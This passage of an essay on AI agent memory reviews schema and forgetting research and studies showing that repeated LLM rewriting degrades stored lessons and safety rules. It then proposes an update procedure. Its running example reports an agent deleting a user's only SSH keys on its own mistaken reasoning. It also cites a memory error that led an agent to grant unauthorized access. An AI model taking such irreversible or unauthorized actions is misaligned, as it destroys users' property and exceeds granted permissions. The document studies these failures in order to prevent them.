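| Support count | One incident |
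| Provenance | The Friday transcript, with the deletion step marked; the list of files in `.ssh`; the backup settings; the transcript of the `.oldeditor` deletion |

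## Fitting a new rule to what is already known

A new rule about Dana's SSH keys has to make sense alongside the other entries in the agent's memory, which may include notes about mistyped paths, backups, and hidden folders that Dana doesn't mind losing. Psychologists use the word schema for an organized body of prior knowledge into which a person or animal fits new experience. A schema can make learning much faster, but it can also change what the learner remembers.

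### Learning in a single trial

In *Schemas and memory consolidation*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007) trained rats to find food in a square arena 1.6 meters wide. On each trial, a rat tasted one of six flavors, such as banana or bacon, in a box at the side. It then had to find the sand-filled well where the researchers had buried more of that flavor. Each flavor was always buried in the same well. The rats had one trial with each flavor every other day, and they took about ten of these sessions to do clearly better than chance.

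After 20 sessions, the researchers replaced two of the flavors and their wells with new ones and gave each rat one trial with each new pair. A day later, in a test with no food in the wells, rats that tasted one of the new flavors dug mainly in the right place. The following day, the researchers destroyed most of the hippocampus in some of the rats. These rats still remembered the old pairs and both new ones, but they couldn't learn further pairs. They had needed the hippocampus to learn the new pairs but not to recall them two days later. Rats that lost the hippocampus three hours after the trial forgot the new pairs. By comparison, the fear memories in Quillfeldt's laboratory still depended on the hippocampus after 35 days.

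The rats might simply have become used to the arena, so Tse and colleagues trained nine others in two rooms. In one room each flavor kept its place, and in the other the researchers reshuffled the flavor-place pairs every two sessions. The rats then had a single trial with each of two new pairs in each room. A day later, they remembered only the new pairs from the stable room. They needed an orderly set of facts to add to, not just familiarity with the room and the procedure.

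*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (Bhattarai and Dragoi, 2026) reports the same speed-up in a maze. Rats needed about 16 sessions to learn their first six pairs of flavors and places, but only about one session for later sets. Part of that difference probably comes from learning how the maze worked, such as not going back to an arm they had already visited. The rats also learned quickly when the researchers changed all six pairs at once, so the schema didn't depend on any particular pair. But when curtains hid the landmarks on the room's walls, the rats' performance fell to chance even on familiar pairs.

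Rats mostly performed at chance on new pairs in the session that introduced them, but did much better in the next session, after resting in a sleep box. They lost that advantage if, during the rest, the researchers disrupted ripples, the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay.

These results suggest that the neocortex learns slowly mainly when new material doesn't fit anything it already holds. *Schema dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011) reports that drugs acting on a frontal part of rats' neocortex could prevent the rats from learning new pairs at all, which suggests that the neocortex takes part from the start. So if a brain already has a suitable schema, it can learn a lasting lesson from one event, as a developer would want an agent to do.

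### The second fright

Earlier frightening experiences can have a similar effect. Concina, Renna and colleagues (2022), in *Prior fear learning enables the rapid assimilation of new fear memories*, taught rats that a tone came before a shock. Two weeks earlier, some of the rats had learned the same about a different tone in a different place, while the others had received shocks that were not paired with a tone.

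The researchers used a drug to block part of the auditory cortex an hour or a day after the new lesson, and later tested how much the rats froze when they heard the new tone. The drug weakened the memory only in rats that had been given the earlier lesson. In those rats, the cortex was helping to store the new memory within an hour, whereas in rats without such experience it normally becomes necessary only much later.

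The earlier lesson had to be of the same kind as the new one. Learning that a smell came before a shock made no difference, and neither did hearing a tone without a shock. A gap of 7 or 24 hours between the two lessons was also too short. To check that the rats weren't simply treating the two tones as one, Concina and colleagues used procedures that reduced the spread of fear from one tone to the other, and the effect remained.

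When the rats learned to fear boxes instead of tones, the results in the anterior cingulate cortex were similar. The rats still needed the hippocampus to make a fast initial record, but an earlier fright shortened the time they depended on it from about two weeks to about one.

### What the schema fills in

New material that fits a schema may also lose detail. In *Schemas provide a scaffold for neocortical integration of new memories over time*, Audrain and McAndrews (2022) had people learn pairs of objects and scenes and tested them after ten minutes and after 72 hours. When a schema linked the object to the scene, memories became coarser between the two tests.

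The best-known evidence that schemas distort memory comes from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 published readers' attempts to retell the Native American story "The War of the Ghosts". In the story, a young man joins a war party. During the fighting he hears that he has been shot, but he feels nothing and decides his companions are ghosts. He goes home and dies the next morning.

DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces one reader's retelling of the story after 20 hours. In it, "some one was injured", the enemy are the ghosts, and the young man comes home "none the worse" before he dies. The reader remembered the ghosts and the death but not the young man's wound, which connected them.

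Other readers made the story more ordinary. According to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, they reordered events, added causes that seemed to be missing, and dropped parts that didn't fit their expectations.

Bartlett published sample retellings without overall figures, and for decades nobody managed to replicate his result. Bergman and Roediger (1999) did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and, where possible, six months. Over time, people forgot more of the story, and a growing share of what they did recall was distorted. After long delays they also added new statements. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, found that practice in recalling a story can both strengthen and distort memory of it. These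 findings don't mean that memory is generally unreliable. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett also reported several examples of detailed, accurate recall.

People who study a list of related words, such as "bed, rest, tired, dream", often falsely remember within minutes that it included "sleep". Longer lists make this more likely, because each related word strengthens the expectation of "sleep". More evidence that fits a familiar pattern can therefore make people more confident about something that never happened.

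### Storing only what is unexpected

*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, by Eleanor Spens and Neil Burgess, shows how a memory system could produce errors like these while making good use of limited space. As with the notebook and the student in Sun and colleagues' model, one network stores events at once and replays them to another. Here the second is a generative network, which learns what such events usually look like. When something new happens, the generative network predicts each part of it. The system stores a part in detail only if the prediction is far enough off. In simplified notation, the value recalled for part $i$ is

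$$r_i=\begin{cases}x_i & \text{if } |x_i-\hat{x}_i|>\theta\\[2pt] \hat{x}_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $x_i$ is what actually happened, $\hat{x}_i$ is what the generative network expects, and $\theta$ is the threshold for storing a detail. With a high threshold, the system saves space but recalls events as more typical than they were.

In one simulation, the generative network learned handwritten digits and then reproduced them. Its versions of each digit were more alike than the originals because it had smoothed out each writer's peculiarities. In another, the researchers stored the same blurred shape with the concept "cube" or "sphere", and the system later recalled the shape that matched the concept. People do something similar when an experimenter tells them what an ambiguous sketch shows and they later draw it from memory. A label at the top of an incident report, such as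 "wrong path" or "excessive permissions", could influence whoever fills in the rest in the same way.

*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) uses a language model, Mistral 7B, to represent the neocortex. The researchers compressed each story into one vector (a list of numbers) and had the model reconstruct the story from it. In one story, a woman named Jane oversleeps and arrives late on her first day at work. In the reconstruction, she also has trouble finding the office. When the researchers asked the model about Jane before it had learned the story, its answer included a possible traffic delay, described as a common reason for being late.

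What the model added depended on the articles it had been trained on. The researchers trained copies of it on encyclopedia articles about different subjects and then on "The War of the Ghosts". In one retelling by the copy trained on health articles, a doctor bandaged the man's wound, and in one by the copy trained on sports articles, the men played football.

The model also added endings to unfinished stories. One story stopped while a guitarist was playing at an audition, but the model's recalled version included the band accepting him. The same mistake could easily happen with Dana's session, which probably ended with the agent reporting a successful clean-up. Without information about the lockout, a model might add that the user was satisfied.

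Spens and Burgess built these systems to explain human memory, and the errors came from compressed vectors and from training. An agent's written lessons would be at risk of similar errors only when a model writes or rewrites them, especially if the record has gaps. The researchers also found that storing one to three surprising phrases with each vector made the recalled stories more accurate and took much less space than storing the full text.

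### When a surprise is easier to remember

People often remember unusual accidents very well, even though such events don't fit their schemas. Van Kesteren, Rijpkema and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidation Differentially Modulates Schema Effects on Memory for Items and Associations*, note that people often remember material better when it fits what they know, but that studies don't always find this.

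One proposed explanation is that the relationship between memory and fit with prior knowledge is U-shaped. The neocortex readily absorbs what fits well, the hippocampus records in detail what strongly violates expectations, and material in between benefits least from either. In line with this, *Striatal and midbrain connectivity with the hippocampus selectively boosts memory* links better memory for things that are new in their context to the hippocampus's connections with the striatum and midbrain.

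The U-shape would be fairly good news for incident records, because the worst parts of an incident are usually the most surprising. The slightly odd facts around them, such as a backup that skips hidden folders, would be more likely to be lost.

How surprising a fact is also depends on what the learner already knows. Any capable language model has learned that reading a file doesn't change its modification date, so it might leave this out of the lesson as too obvious. But the agent that deleted the keys had presumably learned it too and didn't use it at the right moment. A rule sometimes needs to state a familiar fact like this, which a system that stores only what it can't predict would leave out.

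### How new learning overwrites old

New knowledge sometimes conflicts with what the learner already knows. Interference is the damage that learning one thing does to the memory of another. Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024) describe the classic demonstration in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*. In a 1959 experiment, people memorized pairs of words and then learned new partners for the same first words. They forgot some of the original pairs but remembered most. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a simple neural network in a similar way, and it lost nearly all of the original pairs, which they called catastrophic forgetting.

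A network with only two connections is enough to show why it happens. Suppose that Dana has long allowed the agent to delete `.venv` folders. These are hidden folders that hold downloaded software packages, and one command can restore them. The network decides whether to block a deletion by calculating

$$y = w_h h + w_v v,$$

where $h$ is 1 if the folder is hidden, $v$ is 1 if it is a `.venv` folder, and both are otherwise 0. An output near 1 means "block", and an output near 0 means "allow". Both weights start at zero, so the network correctly allows the deletion of `.venv`. After each example, it adjusts each weight in proportion to its error:

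$$\Delta w = 0.5\,(t-y)\,x.$$

Here $t$ is the right answer and $x$ is the input for that weight, either $h$ or $v$. The network now has to learn to block the deletion of `.ssh`.

| Training | $w_h$ | $w_v$ | Output for `.ssh` (should be 1) | Output for `.venv` (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `.ssh` ten times | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `.ssh` and `.venv` in turn, ten times each | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

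Training on `.ssh` alone raises the weight for hidden folders. Because `.venv` is also hidden, the network then blocks a deletion that Dana had approved, even though none of the training examples in this round involved `.venv`. When training alternates between the old `.venv` case and the new `.ssh` case, the network learns a negative weight that cancels the prohibition for `.venv`. It learns about `.ssh` a little more slowly but still allows the deletion Dana approved.

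McClelland and colleagues made the same point in 1995 with a larger network that had already learned about animals and plants. They taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim and can't fly. The network learned quickly when they trained it only on penguins, but its knowledge of other animals suffered. Interleaving penguins with the other examples slowed learning but did little damage. On their theory, hippocampal replay gives the neocortex a similar mix of new and old examples.

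Hewson and colleagues found that networks with 10 or 100 times the necessary capacity retained more of both the old rule and the old individual cases than smaller networks did. Their data sets contained only ten examples, though, and the result doesn't establish whether spare capacity also reduces forgetting when a large language model is trained further.

Interleaving isn't always the best way to teach people, either. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) discusses an experiment in which people learned how events usually unfold in a café and in a bar. The same opening event led to different later events in each place. People who learned about one place at a time did much better on the final test than people who switched between them on every trial. A standard neural network showed the opposite pattern.

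A likely explanation is that people work out that there are two contexts and keep what they learn about each separate. Lu and colleagues gave their network a similar ability. It infers which context it is in and adds a distinct code for that context to its calculations. When it learned four mathematical functions one after another, it forgot only slightly, while an ordinary network forgot severely. A set of separate networks forgot nothing, but each had to learn from scratch what the functions had in common.

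A written rule can include its context in the same way. "Never delete hidden folders" conflicts with the permission to delete `.venv`. Narrowing the rule to "never delete hidden folders that hold the only copy of something" removes the conflict, so the agent can keep both entries.

### Keeping the odd case separate

A rule with exceptions is harder to learn than a rule without them. Psychologists study this by asking people to sort pictures or shapes into two categories. Most items follow a simple rule, but a few that look as if they belong to one category actually belong to the other.

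People make more mistakes when they sort exceptions to a rule than when they sort items that follow it. But *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* reports that they tend to recognize the exceptions better in later memory tests. They seem to store more of an exception's individual features, including ones unrelated to the rule. They need less detail about an ordinary item because the rule is enough to sort it.

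The hippocampus probably helps people learn exceptions to a rule. Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021) note in *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding* that better sorting of exceptions is associated with better hippocampal function. *Complementary white matter networks support flexible concept learning* reports that people who learned the exceptions well had measurable differences on brain scans in several bundles of nerve fibers, including the fornix, which connects the hippocampus to other regions. The scan measure was not related to how well people learned the items that followed the rule. These findings are correlations, so they don't establish that the fibers cause better learning.

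The order of learning matters too. Heffernan and colleagues found that people sorted exceptions more accurately if they met them after seeing items that followed the rule. Their computer model of the hippocampus showed the same effect. A person who doesn't yet know the rule has no reason to notice that an item breaks it. The agent recorded Dana's permission for `.venv` in the less favorable order, before there was a rule against deleting hidden folders, so it had no reason to describe the permission as an exception.

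A brain may not always need to fit its memories into a general rule. In *How do we generalize?* (2021), Taylor, Cortese and colleagues set out to decide whether the brain combines several experiences into a summary or keeps them separate and compares them only when it faces a new situation. They concluded that both accounts are probably valid. Combining experiences carries the risk that people will confuse what they inferred with what they experienced. In an agent's memory, a merge could turn "deleting old build output should be safe" into "the agent has deleted old build output safely", even though nobody ever tried it.

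### Two predictions for agents

The following predictions are inferences from research on brains and small networks. Neither is an established finding about agents.

**An agent will tend to read a new incident as another case of a familiar hazard.** In Dana's session, the agent had the correct path but was wrong about what the folder was for. Suppose its memory already contains ten lessons about commands that acted on the wrong path, like the one that deleted `$HOME`. A model reviewing the session sees another deletion in a home directory, so it might conclude that the agent deleted the wrong folder again and write "print the full path before deleting anything". An agent following this rule would print `/home/dana/.gnupg`, confirm that this was the intended folder, and delete the encryption keys.

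A good reason to doubt this prediction is that the model, unlike Bartlett's readers, can look at the original while it writes. Dana's transcript contains the agent's mistaken reason for the deletion, so a capable model might name the right cause regardless of what else is in its memory.

To find out, a researcher could give a model the same transcript many times with different memories. One memory would contain ten lessons about wrong paths, another ten unrelated lessons of the same length, and a third would be empty. If the model blamed the path equally often in all three conditions, over enough runs to detect a meaningful difference, that would refute the prediction for that model and incident. The researcher should also include an incident that a wrong path did cause. The lessons about paths ought to help there, and a developer would want to know whether that help outweighs any mistakes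 they cause in other incidents.

**A new prohibition may erase an old exception.** After the incident, a model adds "never delete hidden folders" to a memory that already says "`.venv` folders can be deleted without asking". The two entries appear to contradict each other. A process that keeps the latest value, as Anthropic's dreaming does with contradicted entries, could remove the permission. Even if both entries survive, the agent might follow the stricter one. It would then ask Dana about every `.venv` folder, or stop deleting them and let the disk fill up again.

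No weights change here, so the mechanism differs from catastrophic forgetting. But in both, the new lesson covers a feature that the harmful and harmless cases share, and nobody brings up the harmless case while the model is learning.

To test this prediction, a researcher could start with a memory that contains several permissions like the one for `.venv`. A model would add a lesson from Dana's incident to one copy and a lesson from an unrelated incident to another. The researcher would then check whether the permissions are still in each copy and whether an agent still acts on them, since an agent could ignore an entry it can read. If the permissions stayed in the text equally often in both copies, and agents acted on them equally often, the prediction would be wrong for that system.

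The same experiment could test a written version of interleaving by showing the model the approved `.venv` deletions alongside the incident before it writes the rule. If this preserved no more permissions than showing the incident alone, developers would have little reason to use interleaving for written memories.

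## What repeated rewriting does to stored lessons

An agent that works for months updates its memory many times, and each time a model may rewrite existing rules as well as add new ones. A rule about Dana's SSH keys could be rewritten a hundred times in a year even if nothing about those keys changes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeated rewriting affects lessons drawn from correct examples.

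The researchers used several existing benchmarks, including ALFWorld (household chores described in text), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments), WebShop (online shopping) and AppWorld (the simulated apps in IBM's trial). They also built ARC-AGI Stream, a supply of visual puzzles in which a model sees pairs of small colored grids, before and after a change, and has to write a program that makes the same change to new grids. The puzzles come in six families, according to which shapes change, such as the largest shape or the shapes inside a frame. Because the researchers generated the puzzles, they knew each one's family and correct solution, and could see when a model had merged lessons that didn't belong together. All of these benchmarks measure task success, not safety.

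The researchers gave the model that wrote the memory the same records on different schedules. In one-pass consolidation, it read all the records and wrote the memory once, sometimes separately for each type of task. In streamed consolidation, it received the records one at a time or in small batches and updated the memory after each batch, as a working agent would have to. ARC-AGI Stream had three possible actions for a solved puzzle: retain the original solution, delete it, or consolidate it into a written lesson. Some runs forced the model to consolidate every time, some let it choose, and some allowed only retaining and deleting.

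### Nineteen solved puzzles

GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in a set without any memory. The researchers then fed the correct solutions to those same puzzles into the memory over ten rounds. With the resulting lessons in its prompt, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19. With a memory written in one pass, it solved 18 or 19.

One of the paper's case studies suggests how this can happen. After GPT-5.4 had gone through 19 puzzles ten times, its memory contained a single entry, an instruction to treat the largest shape as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out the shapes inside. GPT-5.4 then followed this instruction on a puzzle that only required erasing every shape of one color, and it failed on all ten test grids. Without the memory, it got all ten right.

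When Zhang and colleagues repeated the 19-puzzle experiment ten times, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 55.8% with the streamed memory and 70.0% with the one-pass memory. Streaming again did poorly, but one-pass consolidation fell short of its earlier ceiling. The researchers had picked the 19 puzzles because the model solved them, so some of those original successes were probably luck. The loss from streaming is therefore probably closer to 14 percentage points than to the 47 that the first result suggests.

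They also ran a larger test on the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs.

| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The 33 in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles, but the fall in average success to 38.5% is much larger than the variation between runs, which was about five points. In the second row, average success hardly changed after one round, yet GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons made it more reliable on some puzzles but stopped it from solving others. A memory of safety rules could likewise perform well on average while no longer protecting against a particular hazard.

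### More updates, worse lessons

On several benchmarks, memory helped at first and then became less useful. In WebShop, a method that distills workflows from past runs scored 0.64 after 8 examples and 0.20 after 128, the same as without memory. Later models showed a similar pattern when run inside a coding agent that could freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory. The percentages below are for 50 puzzles.

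| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Comparing the last score with the best exaggerates the decline, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck and the last score can never exceed it. The same problem affects the finding that all seven published memory systems the researchers tested declined from their peak in at least one setting. Comparing the last column with the first, which shows scores with no memory, is fairer. By that measure, 400 steps of experience did little good overall, but only two of the four models got worse. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ended five puzzles below where they started, GLM 5.2 ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended four puzzles ahead.

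In a test with household chores, GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons from a pool of successful runs, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then revised them 200 times using runs from the same pool. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 chores with the original lessons, 22 with the final version, and 19 without memory. In the final version, 21 of the 38 entries contained nearly the same instruction to light objects with a desk lamp, which matters for only 8 of the 48 chores. The revisions had also removed a useful tip that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. Because a weak model did the revising, the decline may have more to do with letting such a model maintain a better model's lessons than with rewriting in general.

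Prompt length doesn't explain these declines. When the researchers padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), accuracy fell by less than four points.

### How a good lesson goes bad

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms. The first is **grouping the wrong episodes together**. In one run, the researchers made GPT-5.4 turn every puzzle into a lesson as soon as it arrived. An entry about keeping the shapes inside a frame picked up one step from each of two other puzzle families: looking for a matching shape outside the frame, then coloring the center of the inner shape. No puzzle in the set needed this combination. When the model could choose what to keep, it stored clean examples of all six families, but only after seeing 568 puzzles.

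The second mechanism is that rewriting **removes the conditions under which a lesson applies**. One ScienceWorld entry recommended a lighter, fire source or oven for changing the state of a food or substance. This works for boiling water, but the benchmark also includes freezing. Without the condition "when the task requires heating", the rule could lead an agent to heat something it needed to freeze. In a sequence of 15 science tasks, a memory that accumulated lessons from all the tasks so far ended 203 points behind one written afresh for each task. As judged by a language model, overgeneralized entries built up about five times as fast in the accumulated memory.

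The third is **overfitting to a narrow stream**. When the researchers repeatedly fed puzzles from a single family into the memory, the solver still did well on exact repeats but failed on slight variations. The household chores also produced an overly specific entry, an instruction to put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, although other chores of the same type end at a countertop or a shelf.

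Repeatedly rewriting a single lesson can also remove the one detail that made it useful. GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times from a puzzle that involved recoloring the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size", but the last referred to "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", which doesn't say what to measure. In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web page about the research, Zhang argues that this happens because each update is newly generated text, which the next update treats as fact. In this account, the most surprising details are the most likely to disappear, so the memory drifts toward the kind of lesson the model would typically generate. This resembles what happened to Bartlett's readers and fits the loss of "max size" well, but it is an interpretation that the experiments don't test directly.

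In another of the paper's cases, the memory system counted votes for each rule. Over 200 updates, one entry changed from advice about examining objects with a lamp to "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal". By then it had 99 votes, most of them for earlier versions that said something else. A support count in an incident record can go wrong in the same way if it stays with an entry whose text changes.

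In the other case, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 failed attempts alongside successful ones, hoping it would remove bad entries. The model noticed a bug that recurred in the failed programs, mistook it for an intended rule, and wrote instructions for applying it. Incident logs consist largely of failed runs, so a model that reads them could make the same mistake. After Dana's incident, it might record "hidden folders unchanged for a year are leftovers" as a finding, when that assumption was the error.

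### Which part of the update does the damage

The researchers also compared versions of the update that differed in what the model could see and change. In each version, GPT-5.4 processed 400 solved puzzles one at a time and had to write a lesson from each. The researchers then tested the model on 50 new puzzles from the same families. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of them.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
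|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the existing ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the existing ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No lessons: the solver saw the original solutions | 76.6% |

The 43.2% and 64.0% conditions differ only in whether the model could edit, so comparing them gives the clearest estimate of the harm from editing in place. The 50.0% and 64.0% conditions differ only in whether it could delete lessons, which helped, presumably by removing bad or redundant ones. The gap between 50.0% and 70.0% shows the effect of having old lessons in view while writing new ones. If an early lesson is slightly wrong, the model can carry the mistake into the next one.

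The last step, from 70.0% to 76.6%, is supposed to show what is lost when a model first turns a solution into a lesson, but much of it may reflect the advantage of code over prose. The original solutions were working programs. When the solver saw them described in ordinary language instead, it scored 70.4%, almost the same as with the hidden-memory lessons.

Zhang and colleagues report no variation between runs for the three middle figures and a standard deviation of 6.8 points for the 43.2%, so the difference between 43.2% and 50.0% could easily be due to chance. The benefit of hiding old lessons also depended on the schedule, and when puzzles arrived eight at a time, hiding old lessons made the results slightly worse. The model couldn't tell what it had already written, so it stored nearly five times as many entries and eventually overran its context window. The advantage of deleting over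 editing was more consistent. With eight puzzles at a time, adding and deleting scored 66.0%, compared with 47.8% for rewriting.

### Keeping the episodes, and why that isn't enough

These results are a good reason to keep raw episodes. In ARC-AGI Stream, the written lessons alone did no better than having no memory, while the retained solutions alone gave nearly all the benefit of using both. GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of the household chores without memory, 90% with logs of all the past runs in its prompt, and 58% to 85% with lessons from three distillation methods. Letting the model decide when to consolidate was less clearly useful. Over ten runs, it did better than forced consolidation when puzzles arrived one at a time (49.0% against 43.2%) but worse when they arrived eight at a time (39.8% against 47.8%).

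Some distilled lessons did beat the logs. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with lessons from ACE, a method that maintains a growing playbook, and at most 70% with any version of the logs. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% with ACE when the method had access to correct answers, against 73% with logs. The logs were also prose summaries of each run, so even the "raw" condition was partly compressed. IBM's trial, in which 191 lightly merged lessons did much better than 12 heavily merged ones, also suggests that the degree of compression matters more than whether there is any.

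Logs also grow without limit. Jayaram and colleagues describe an agent that learned the same lesson about reading long lists page by page from five different tasks. If the software retrieves only a few entries, copies of that lesson can crowd out all the others. Adding lessons without removing any is also unsafe. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that once earlier facts had reversed, memories that only accumulated entries did worse than no memory, while memories that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. If Dana fixed the backup to include hidden folders, an agent that still had the old note beside the new one could follow either.

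Repeated consolidation can work if the agent keeps the originals. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, an agent that repeatedly condenses older parts of its history but keeps the original messages below each summary, so it can open a summary and read the details. When the researchers replaced the repeated condensing with cutting off old material, accuracy at choosing the right software tool fell from 78.7% to 65.7%. When they stopped the agent from opening its summaries, accuracy on questions about changing facts fell from 41% to 27%. The first comparison shows only that condensing is better than discarding, but that still means repeated rewriting needn't ruin a memory.

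Other designs from 2026 also protect the record while the lessons change. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent revises its notes and a general guide but leaves its recorded history unchanged. In one example, the agent corrected the guide to say which kind of game creature a message had named and that its earlier, more specific identification was unconfirmed. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by storing general knowledge separately from a permanent event log and deriving it from that log by a fixed procedure, so anyone can rerun the procedure and get the same result.

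### From puzzles to safety rules

These experiments used puzzles rather than safety incidents, and puzzles differ from safety rules in ways that matter. Some direct evidence about rules comes from research on compaction, in which an agent running out of context replaces its history with a summary. Compaction usually happens within one session, whereas consolidation maintains a memory across sessions, but in both a model replaces a text with a shorter one.

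Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compact 20 sets of instructions from real agents, using a prompt that told it to keep safety rules. It preserved 53% of those rules after one round and 10% after five. Losing rules at the same rate every round would have left about 4%, so the rules that survived the first round were somewhat more durable than the rest.

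Rules can disappear from an agent's summaries without measurably affecting its task scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. But for the two models with the largest context windows, summarizing more often made no measurable difference to task scores. The agents could reread their files to see what they were building, but the rules existed only in the text that the summary replaced. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

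Safety rules almost certainly lose their applicability conditions too, and the consequences depend on which words disappear. If a rule about hidden folders loses only its exception, the agent starts blocking harmless deletions, and Dana will probably notice. If the whole rule disappears, nobody notices until another folder is lost. Conditions on who authorized something can also disappear. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes a casual, hedged remark that became a confident statement of fact in memory, which an agent then relied on to grant unauthorized access. The "suspected cause" in an incident record could easily lose the word "suspected" in the same way.

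Wrong grouping is likely to happen with incidents too, and may be worse. A model could easily merge the deletion of Dana's keys with the deletion of `$HOME`, although the two had different causes and need different checks. GPT-5.4 needed hundreds of puzzles to tell six clearly defined families apart, and a developer may have only a dozen incidents with no agreed categories.

It is less clear whether overfitting will carry over to safety rules in the same form. A single bug can produce a burst of nearly identical reports, which could lead to overfitting. But serious incidents are rare, so a memory that held only safety rules might need a dozen updates a year, while the puzzle memory went through 400. That advantage disappears if the rules share a memory with coding tips and a model rewrites the whole memory after every session.

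Two of the findings may not carry over to safety at all. A vague lesson is nearly useless for a puzzle with one right answer, but a vague rule such as "ask before deleting anything you didn't create" would have saved the keys, though it would also have led to some extra questions. The advantage of raw episodes may also be smaller for safety. The test puzzles came from the same six families as the stored solutions, so a stored solution was often close to the answer. The next safety incident may look quite different from the last, and some experiments suggest that general rules transfer to unfamiliar tasks better than individual cases do.

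Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the puzzle solver's prompt, which raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt instructed the solver to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning. The same instruction would be dangerous for safety rules, because Dana's agent had reasoned its way to deleting the keys and would have ignored the rule when it was needed.

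### An update procedure

The following procedure combines the parts with the best support. No one has tested the whole of it on safety rules.

1. **Keep the originals.** Store the transcript and the other evidence where the model that writes the rules can't change them.
2. **Write the new lesson before looking at the old ones.** The model drafts it from the episode alone, then compares it with the existing rules. This should avoid copying old mistakes, as hiding the memory did in the one-at-a-time test, without filling the memory with duplicates.
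3. **Group before merging.** Sort incidents by cause, and leave a lesson on its own if its cause is unclear. Merge two lessons only if following one amounts to following the other, which was IBM's test. It is better to wait for several related cases than to merge after each one. With forced consolidation, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0% when puzzles arrived 32 at a time and 43.2% when they arrived singly. A severe incident still gets its own narrow rule immediately.
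4. **Rebuild from the episodes.** When a rule has to change, the model writes a new version from all the linked transcripts, including the harmless comparison cases. *OpsMem* (2026), a memory for diagnosing failures, revises an entry by deleting it and creating a new one, subject to review. That alone isn't enough, because a new entry paraphrased from the old one is still an edit.
5. **Check what is missing.** Omission is the most common error. In *TRUSTMEM* (2026), even the most reliable method left out something important in about 8% of updates, while it distorted or invented information in fewer than 0.2%. If errors were independent, ten such updates would have a 57% chance of including at least one omission. A reviewer should compare the exceptions one by one and run the new rule on the stored cases. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring drift by the numerical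 similarity between a memory and a trusted reference, but a rule that has lost only the word "not" may still score as very similar.
6. **Retire the old version.** Remove it from what the agent reads, but keep it in the archive with its own support count, so that the new rule doesn't inherit votes for different words.
7. **Protect the wording between updates.** Routine summaries should copy safety rules exactly. Zerhoudi and colleagues label each line by type, copy the safety rules word for word, and have a program check that they are all still there. This preserved 96% of the rules over five rounds.

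Suppose the agent later overwrites the only copy of Dana's cloud credentials in `.aws` with an empty file. A model that edits the existing rule might produce "before deleting or overwriting a hidden folder, check for a backup", which drops the instruction to look inside and no longer covers ordinary folders. A model that rebuilds the rule works from both incident transcripts and the harmless deletion of `.oldeditor`, so it can extend "deleting" to "deleting or overwriting" and keep the rest, with a support count of two.

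## Training incidents into a model's weights

A developer can avoid rewriting lessons by training them into the model's weights instead. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

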